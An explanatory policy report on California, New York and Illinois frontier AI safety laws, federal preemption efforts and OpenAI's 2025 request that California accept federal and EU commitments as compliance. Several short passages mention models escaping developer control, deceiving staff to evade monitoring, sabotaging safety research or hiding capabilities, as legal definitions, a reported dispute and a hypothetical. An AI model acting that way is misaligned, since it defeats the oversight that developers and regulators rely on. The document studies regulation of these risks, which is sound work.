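# Should state AI safety laws defer to federal and international frameworks?

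## Who makes the safety rules for advanced AI in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. The binding safety rules for the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, come from California, New York and Illinois, whose governors signed them between September 2025 and July 2026. These laws require a small number of companies to publish how they guard against disasters and to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. Developers, officials and advocates disagree about whether a state should now accept commitments that a company has made to the federal government or under a European code, defer to a national law that does not yet exist, or keep enforcing its own rules regardless of federal action.

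States can pass AI safety laws without federal permission. The Constitution gives Congress specific powers and leaves states a general authority, called the police power, to protect their residents' health and safety. Congress can also regulate AI because trade in it crosses state lines, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Until Congress acts, however, there is little federal law for a state AI safety law to conflict with.

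Congress has come closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing federal rules to replace them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and then dropped it. President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring said it was uncertain whether such a standard could survive in court without clear authority from Congress.

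### The three state laws

California was the first state to enact a safety law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then commissioned a report on what a frontier AI law should look like. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. According to the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acted because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports required by the law, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

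New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, and it closely tracks California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

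Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state House passed it unanimously, OpenAI endorsed it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, followed in January 2028 by the duty to publish a framework and the duty to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither other state imposes.

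All three laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any such developer whose models people in the state can use, largely regardless of where the company is based. The firm counted only a handful of models above the computing threshold in July 2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies.

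The heart of each law is the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits "catastrophic risk". That term has a precise meaning. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

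- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A framework has to explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers from training that make the model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The laws let the company choose the safety thresholds, but they require it to follow the framework it has published, and the state can penalise it if it does not. Anyone who proposes a substitute for a state law therefore has to say what would replace that enforceable promise.

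Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most involve harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They ordinarily have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but only 24 hours in all three when lives are in imminent danger.

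Civil penalties reach $1 million per violation in California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents.

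### The federal and European frameworks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by mid-2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a draft House bill would give CAISI a statutory basis.

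Providers of general-purpose models can sign the voluntary EU Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding law. Like the state laws, the code's safety and security chapter covers frameworks, risk assessment and incident reports. The Act's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

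- **June 2025:** The New York legislature passes the first version of the RAISE Act. Around the same time Congress debates, and then drops, the ten-year moratorium.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI proposes that California accept federal and European commitments in place of its own requirements.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Trump issues the order against state AI laws. Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
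- **March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a light-touch national framework that would override state AI laws. Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS credits this with reviving the administration's interest in safety.
- **June 2026:** A new executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft whose frontier provisions Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.
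- **July 2026:** Pritzker signs SB 315. Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- **September 2026:** McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, finds lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development, but no quick path to a law. The Senate enters its last week before the midterm elections with only a measure on AI's electricity costs in plausible reach, as News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) describes.
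- **December 2026:** Congress has still passed no general AI safety law. The RAISE Act and the first Illinois duties are weeks from taking effect.

### Ways to fit state and federal rules together

Critics of states setting their own AI rules call the result a patchwork. *Harmonisation* means making different governments' rules consistent, whether or not each government keeps its own power to enforce them. *Deference* is a state's choice to accept another body's framework in place of some or all of its own requirements.

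In *preemption*, federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees. States can displace local law in the same way. California's SB 53, for example, overrides any local rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025.

Federal preemption can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the federal rule. The advocacy group ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since it displaces weaker state pollution standards but not stricter ones. In a statute, the difference can be a single sentence. Duke University's one-page guide to preemption (2022) describes a floor as an express preemption provision plus a savings clause, which preserves stricter state requirements.

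A state can defer to federal or international frameworks through a *safe harbour*, a rule under which meeting a stated condition counts as complying with the law or protects against a penalty. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have treated a developer as meeting the bill's publication requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements or signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A state can also defer more cautiously through an *equivalence clause*, which accepts a designated federal rule only if that rule is at least about as strict as the state's own.

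Suppose a state demands an incident report within 15 days, and a federal rule demands one within 30.

| Arrangement | What happens to the state's 15-day rule | When the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | It stands | To the state by day 15, to the federal agency by day 30 |
| Harmonisation | Both governments move to one deadline, say 20 days | To both by day 20 |
| Deference | The state accepts the federal report instead | To the federal agency by day 30 |
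| Equivalence clause | It stands, because 30 days is laxer | To the state by day 15, to the federal agency by day 30 |
| Federal floor | It stands, because it is stricter | To the state by day 15, to the federal agency by day 30 |
| Federal ceiling | It falls | To the federal agency by day 30 |
| Safe harbour for companies with a federal testing agreement | It stands for everyone else | By day 30 for companies with an agreement; by day 15 to the state for the rest |

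Several rows have the same dates, but they are different arrangements and could require different filings if the numbers changed. If the federal deadline were 10 days, an equivalence clause would let the company file once, with the federal agency, while in a plain patchwork it would still owe the state a separate report by day 15.

Deference and a federal ceiling also look the same to a company, but a state that has deferred can change its mind at its next legislative session, while a ceiling lasts until Congress lifts it or it expires. A current proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

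Congress might also write the 30-day rule without mentioning the states. Courts would then have to decide whether the two deadlines conflict. A company could meet both by reporting within 15 days, but courts could still find a conflict. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for members of Congress, that the Supreme Court has also struck down state rules that frustrated a federal plan for uniform regulation or went past a limit that Congress meant as a ceiling. Whether the state can enforce its deadline could therefore depend on what judges think Congress intended by choosing 30 days.

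### The positions

There are five positions in the dispute. The first is that states should defer now by treating a developer as compliant if it has signed a federal testing agreement or the European code. OpenAI proposed this to California in August 2025.

Others want one federal law that overrides the state ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal law can do good only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". Londono wrote it for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework.

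In a third approach, states pass matching laws first, and Congress later adopts the common version for the whole country. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", and by 2026 it was describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. CSIS takes a similar view, treating the state laws as experiments that could become the model for a federal law.

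Defenders of independent state rules want each state to remain free to go further than its neighbours and the federal government, even after Congress acts. Some would have a state give up its own requirement only where the outside rule replacing it is at least about as strict. All three state laws already allow this for certain federal rules.

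## OpenAI's 2025 proposal that California accept federal and European commitments

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through the California Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

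OpenAI said it had already made both commitments. It had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had committed to work with CAISI on evaluations of its models' national-security-related capabilities. The company would therefore have met the test almost as soon as California adopted it.

Lehane referred to requirements "being contemplated in California" but did not name SB 53. In a blog post the next day, OpenAI (2025) described a choice between clear national standards and a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 proposals then before state legislatures. OpenAI did not say how many of those proposals concerned severe risks from frontier models.

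OpenAI sent the letter just after Congress dropped its moratorium on state AI laws. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) called it a turnaround for a company that had long wanted the federal government to override the states, but now seemed to think California could deliver uniform rules sooner. PYMNTS added that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European code before agreeing to it, and that a company about to spend money on following the code would naturally like other governments to accept it. That may well explain why OpenAI made the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

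### SB 53 in August 2025

The bill then before the Assembly was tougher on large developers than the law Newsom eventually signed. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the version of July 17, which was the current text when Lehane wrote. A large developer had to:

- write, follow and publish a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the frontier AI framework;
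- publish a transparency report with each new model, including its reasons for releasing it;
- publish its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it used internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the attorney general;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own protocol;
- protect whistleblowers and give staff an internal way to raise concerns;
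- hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030.

Penalties ranged from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

The Assembly's privacy committee had added the audit requirement in mid-July over the technology industry's objections, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), compared self-assessment by developers to letting students grade their own exams. Few firms could yet do such audits, so the committee set them to start in 2030, giving the market four years to grow. The auditor would determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and whether any parts of the protocol were too unclear to assess compliance.

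Neither question made it into law. On August 29 the appropriations committee removed the audit and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of Lehane's letter published on Substack within days. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 text, *SB 53* (2025), has the higher threshold and lists no audit duty. More amendments followed, and the bill's author, Senator Wiener, went through them at a September 11 hearing, which CalMatters transcribed as *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

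| Provision | Text of July 17 | Text after the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Frontier developers below that line | No disclosure duties | Basic safety disclosures |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Published | Sent confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
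| Changes to who counts as "large" | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The dates alone do not establish that Lehane's letter led to these changes. Trade associations had been asking for amendments since July, and a witness for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified at the September hearing that the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The change Lehane asked for is not among those in the table.

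### The argument in six premises

Lehane did not number his reasons, and he gave some of them only a sentence. Filled out to be as strong as they can be, they come to this:

1. Overlapping duties waste effort. Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A developer that has already set down how it assesses catastrophic risk gains little from doing so again in another format, and the people who write the second document are probably the people who would otherwise be working on the risks. Small differences make things worse. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, set different deadlines for reporting an incident, so a single event would have started two clocks.

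2. National bodies can run tests that a state cannot. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon may take classified information and people with clearance to use it. California was not planning to hire such people. Its Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff for SB 53, a mix of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus some outside consultants. The expert group that Newsom had convened on frontier AI also suggested that states could draw on federal institutions' infrastructure and expertise for standardised risk evaluations.

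3. Recognition rewards developers for working with those bodies. A developer can decline a CAISI agreement. California cannot force one on it, but it can make an agreement worth having by lifting state duties in return. If that persuades even one reluctant company to open its models to federal testers, the public gets a kind of scrutiny that Sacramento could not have supplied.

4. Small firms need exemptions. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on a company with twenty employees than on one with several thousand. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI wrote in the blog post. Lehane warned against creating a version for AI of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970s law that, in OpenAI's telling, made housing dramatically harder to build because nobody had understood its wider effects.

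5. Inconsistent rules help Chinese rivals. Lehane expected companies in China to ignore American state laws. If he was right, time spent reconciling those laws is a handicap that only American developers carry.

6. California can set the model for other states. Legislatures often copy it. If California accepted a common set of frameworks and others followed, the number of separate regimes would shrink without Congress having to pass anything.

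From these Lehane concluded that California should treat a developer that has signed as compliant with the state's requirements.

Most of the letter's premises are at least plausible, and a couple are hard to dispute. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap*, which criticizes the letter throughout, agrees that California should not be testing models against classified biological threats. But some of the premises give little support to the conclusion.

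SB 53 required developers to publish, to report and to keep their commitments. It did not require California to test any models, so the superior skill of federal testers is no reason to drop those duties (whether a state has the capacity to enforce them is a separate argument). The complaint about China concerns *inconsistent* rules, so identical state laws, each enforced by that state's attorney general, would answer it just as well. And California sets an example whatever it does. Wiener made the same prediction as Lehane, in support of the opposite policy, when he told the September hearing that passing SB 53 would send a "very, very loud signal around the country". He said he would have preferred a single federal regulation but was not counting on one.

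A reward for cooperation can only influence developers that have not yet cooperated. OpenAI had already made both commitments, so California would have rewarded it without getting anything new in return.

That leaves the waste of duplicated effort, which does support some form of recognition, and the burden on small firms.

### Small firms and the revenue threshold

When Lehane wrote, SB 53 already exempted small firms. The July 17 text applied only to developers that exceeded both the computing threshold and $100 million in revenue. The privacy committee had added the revenue test to spare startups, using a figure Anthropic had recently suggested in a transparency proposal. The bill would not have required a protocol, report or audit from a company with $20 million in revenue, even if it had trained the largest model in the world.

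Few such companies could have existed anyway. According to Wiener's statement in the committee's analysis, the developers above the computing threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

Lehane's concern about startups can be read more charitably, because he was writing about California's approach to AI in general, including a possible liability regime, and SB 53 was not the only bill that might have affected startups. The July text of SB 53 also let the attorney general change the thresholds by redefining "large developer" from 2027. But it limited any new definition to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, and barred the attorney general from adding smaller ones without a new act of the legislature. The concern fits the final bill slightly better than the version available when Lehane wrote, because the September amendments gave smaller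 frontier developers some new, basic disclosure duties.

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups thought the exemption was a mistake, so no threshold could have satisfied both them and OpenAI. They objected that SB 53 was based on the developer's size when it should have been based on the model's risk, and they cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful system.

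The deeper difficulty is that Lehane's main proposal does nothing for small firms as such. It helps firms that have signed something. A startup with no federal agreement and no place on the European code's list of signatories would have stayed under whatever state rules applied to it, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that had signed would have been free of them. Exempting small firms and exempting signatories are two separate requests. Lehane made both in the same paragraph, and SB 53 had already granted the one about small firms. (By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to add monitoring and security duties to SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted a software executive who thought these would burden newer competitors.)

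### Signing is not complying

SB 53 required developers to take certain actions, but Lehane's rule would have let them comply by signing a commitment, whether or not they kept it.

The AI Act still binds providers that sign the European Union's own code. *The Safe Harbor Trap* points out that, oddly, California would have kept fewer means of enforcement over signatories under the proposal than the EU chose to keep for itself.

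A dispute in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, suggests what would have been lost under OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework called for special safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken a promise that SB 53 made binding.

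OpenAI denied the allegation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods). The model, it said, had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

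The Midas Project may be wrong about this. But with SB 53 as enacted, the attorney general can look into the matter and take it to court. Had California adopted Lehane's rule, there would have been nothing to look into, because OpenAI had signed, and signing was all that compliance required. The dispute is also close to the second question that the abandoned audit would have put to an outsider every year, namely whether a developer's protocol is clear enough for anyone to tell if the developer has followed it. (Those audits would not have begun until 2030, so they would have come too late for this case.)

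### One agreement for every duty

Under Lehane's proposed rule, a developer could have met all of the state's requirements by either signing the European code or reaching an agreement with a federal agency. It could therefore have chosen whichever option was less demanding.

Suppose a company has not signed the European code and has agreed only to let CAISI test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its models then deceives the staff who monitor it. An engineer warns her managers, who punish her for it, and the company tells the public that nothing is wrong. Under the July text of SB 53, the company would have had 15 days to report the deception to the attorney general, the engineer could have sued over the retaliation, and the false statement would itself have been a violation. Under Lehane's rule, the company's agreement to cyberattack tests would have counted as compliance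 with all of these duties, even if it had nothing to do with them.

Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and by mid-2026 five developers had agreements with CAISI. If SB 53 covers all five, then under the proposal California would by then have been enforcing its main safety duties against three developers at most, and perhaps none. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports a similar argument from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, that the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode sponsored the bill, but the wording of the letter seems to support him.

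Lehane also did not say which agreements count as "safety-oriented" or who decides whether another framework is "parallel" to California's. He gave the state no role in checking that signatories do what they promised. He did not explain how a developer could lose its status, or whether withdrawing from the qualifying agreement would end it.

Some of this is to be expected in a three-page letter that is not a draft statute, and Lehane offered to discuss the details with Newsom's staff. In one passage he wrote more loosely of integrating the *provisions* of the code and of CAISI agreements into "any compliance pathway", which could mean something closer to a comparison of duties. He also said that OpenAI would gladly be the first to sign a "California Approach" that reinforced the other standards, but did not describe its contents. PYMNTS summarised the proposal as making signatories "presumptively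 compliant". A state can try to rebut a presumption, but the word "presumptively" does not appear in the letter. In the sentence containing the actual request, which he put in bold, Lehane wrote that developers should count as compliant "when they sign".

### Harmonisation and substitution

OpenAI called its proposal harmonisation, which was accurate in the broad sense of the word. *The Safe Harbor Trap* defines harmonisation more narrowly, as aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its own power to enforce. It distinguishes this from substitution, in which compliance with one framework automatically counts as compliance with another, leaving the second with no independent force. Its main charge is that Lehane asked for substitution and called it harmonisation.

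Under harmonisation, for example, a developer might report an incident on one form, by one deadline, to EU, federal and California regulators, and any of the three could act on it. Under substitution, the developer sends the form only to EU or federal regulators, and California has no say in the response. The developer writes one report either way, so avoiding duplicated effort is as good a reason for harmonisation as for substitution.

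Lehane's rule was in one respect weaker than the substitution his critics objected to, because it did not require compliance with the other framework. *The Safe Harbor Trap* defines substitution as beginning with that compliance.

The July text of SB 53 already contained a little harmonisation. It required the attorney general to take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards before redefining "large developer". It let developers redact published documents to protect national security, and it did not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agreement had forbidden a company to disclose a test result that SB 53 required it to publish, the company would probably not have had to publish the result, but it would still have had to meet the bill's other requirements. A court might have had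 to decide whether that kind of agreement was a contract.

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that recognition need not be this loose, because a state could add the missing conditions. It could recognise an outside framework duty by duty, so that a published European safety framework would satisfy California's requirement to publish a protocol, but the whistleblower rules would still apply. (The Illinois bill with a safe harbour for companies bound by European or federal commitments was limited in this way, to publication requirements.) The state could make recognition depend on continued compliance, and end it when a developer withdrew or a regulator found a breach. It could also ask for copies of whatever the developer files elsewhere, and keep the power to sue over false statements.

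A rule like that would meet nearly every objection above. It would also keep the most persuasive parts of Lehane's case, because developers would not have to write the same document twice, and companies that had held back from federal testing would still have some reason to agree to be tested.

It would save developers less than Lehane's version, though. State officials would have to read the European filings and decide whether they met the same requirements, and a developer that broke its promises would still face enforcement by California's attorney general. Developers would save only on paperwork, and how much would depend on how far the duties overlap. Lehane claimed only that the European requirements were similar to "many" of California's. An equivalence clause is a more cautious version of such a rule, and California included one for certain federal rules in SB 53 before Newsom signed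 it.

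## The case for one federal law that overrides the states

OpenAI asked California to defer voluntarily. Supporters of federal preemption want Congress to pass a law that takes that decision away from the state. They include the Trump administration, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Cato Institute, and TechFreedom, a Washington think tank that is generally wary of regulating technology. They disagree about what the law should contain. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, while Trahan has sponsored legislation that would require outside audits.

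### Why Congress

A developer trains a model once, often using data centres in several states, and then sells access to it across the whole country on the same day. The White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security in the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. The framework concluded that states should not regulate AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Some opponents of the preemption bills agree that AI development is an interstate activity. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism*, a critique of those bills from the Institute for Law & AI, that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development because so much of it is interstate commerce.

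The worst risks are national too. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across state borders, and the federal government has expertise that the states lack. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) uses the Illinois audits to illustrate the states' limits. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Auditors may therefore compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and revoke licences.

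California is also so large that developers will probably apply its requirements everywhere. They cannot easily train one model for Californians and another for Texans, and a safety framework published for Californians can be read by anyone. People in Texas and Florida would then live under rules written by lawmakers they did not elect.

That is a fair complaint about democracy, but it weakens the more common complaint about fifty sets of rules. If a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest one, it has one demanding standard to meet, plus some extra filing. Fifty laws become a much bigger problem if they conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another, and the three existing laws are close to copies of each other. (What the remaining differences cost is a separate question.)

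The first two arguments also justify only a federal law, not a ban on state ones, because a federal minimum standard would bring in the same expertise and national coverage while letting California go further. Only the complaints about California's reach and about conflicting duties are reasons to stop states from exceeding that standard.

### Do state safety laws help China?

In its March 2025 submission to the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. It warned that Chinese developers would benefit if American ones had to comply with burdensome state rules. Lehane made much the same point to Newsom five months later.

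This argument holds only if some state duty delays American models or makes them work less well. Because of their timing, most of the duties in the three laws do neither. Companies report incidents after they happen. The big developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them, and they need to review them only once a year. The transparency report on a new model is due by the day of release, so a company might have to delay the release, but only until its own staff finished the report. The Illinois audits are a real burden, because from 2028 they will take up staff time and give outsiders access to material that a Chinese rival would value. The main federal bills would require audits as well.

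The duty most likely to delay a launch is a company's duty to keep the commitments in its own framework. If it has committed to certain safeguards for models with dangerous cyber skills, it has to build them before release or change the framework. But it can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. It can also commit to very little in the first place. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms.

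None of the three states requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. As they stand, these laws seem unlikely to delay an American company by more than a few days relative to a Chinese competitor.

The case for preemption is stronger as a prediction about what states might do. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If several states adopted rules like that, and each state's attorney general decided what was unreasonable, a careful company might well hold back a finished model for months. Bullock calls the fear of state overregulation legitimate but "currently speculative", and says the same of fears of existential risk from future AI. Congress could guard against overregulation with a fairly narrow law that reserved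 to the federal government any power to block a release and left state reporting requirements alone.

Using China as a reason to prefer Congress has another problem. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as already covering a Chinese developer that is large enough and whose models Californians can use. California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, and so would the Justice Department, although the federal government can restrict imports and a state cannot. If Chinese companies ignore American safety rules, they will have an advantage over companies that follow them, whether the rules are state or federal.

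The most dramatic interruption to an American model in 2026 came from the federal government. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock says the department had to improvise with powers designed for other things and that Anthropic got no due process, though without arguing that the decision was necessarily wrong. The episode is perhaps a better argument for a federal statute than anything the states have done.

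### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. (By June 2026, the company had switched to a plan that starts with matching state laws.) In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without creating federal safety rules to replace those laws.

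Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to keep the moratorium. Its supporters cut it to five years, added exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology, and tied it to new federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition to preemption was less solid than that vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment that removed it, published her own preemption bill the following March.

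According to Bullock, the moratorium was unusual because it was very broad and included no federal policy to replace state laws. Congress had sometimes overridden state law to deregulate. In 1978, for example, it stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, but it left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else.

In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That failed as well. The December executive order followed. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written by a lawyer at TechFreedom, checked what had become of its instructions by June 22, 2026:

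| Instruction in the December 2025 order | Position on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Not published; due March 11 |
| Commerce Department to announce that states with such laws lose certain broadband funds | Not published; due March 11 |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | Waiting for the Commerce Department's list |
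| Federal Trade Commission to explain when its power over deceptive practices overrides state law | Not published; promised "very soon" in April |

By then the administration had turned to Congress, asking in its March 2026 framework for a law that would override state AI rules that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would still decide where companies can build data centres and how their own police and schools use AI.

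### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties override state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it does not bind state officials such as California's attorney general. A president who wants to stop a state law without new legislation therefore has to use the courts, agencies that already have the necessary power, or federal funding.

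The administration's most obvious argument in court against a state safety law is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets judges strike down some state laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has not acted. The argument is strongest against states that favour their own businesses. It is weaker against California's SB 53, since many of the companies that law regulates are Californian.

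Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show how much a state law's survival can depend on whether Congress has legislated on the subject. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in very tight confinement. Almost all of the farms were outside California, and the farmers said the law would force them to change how they operated everywhere. The Court ruled against them, refusing to hold that a state law is invalid merely because its practical effect is to control what people do in other states. Critics of SB 53 make a very similar complaint.

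The earlier case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), went the other way. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. But Congress had already barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held unanimously that California could not get round this by regulating the sale of the meat instead. Had Congress passed an equally clear clause on AI development, SB 53 would probably be in the position of the second law. Without one, it looks more like the first. (Developers could also argue that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech, which would be a separate fight.)

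The Justice Department's task force had one early success. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people. Two weeks later, the department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. The legislature has since replaced it with a milder one.

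Jung counts this as a win, and politically it was, but it is a weak precedent because the state had stopped defending its right to enforce the law before the court acted. The law also had little to do with catastrophic risk. Jung doubts that lawsuits alone will be enough. They are slow and deal with one law at a time, and in Colorado the department relied on a private company to bring the case, which may not always be possible.

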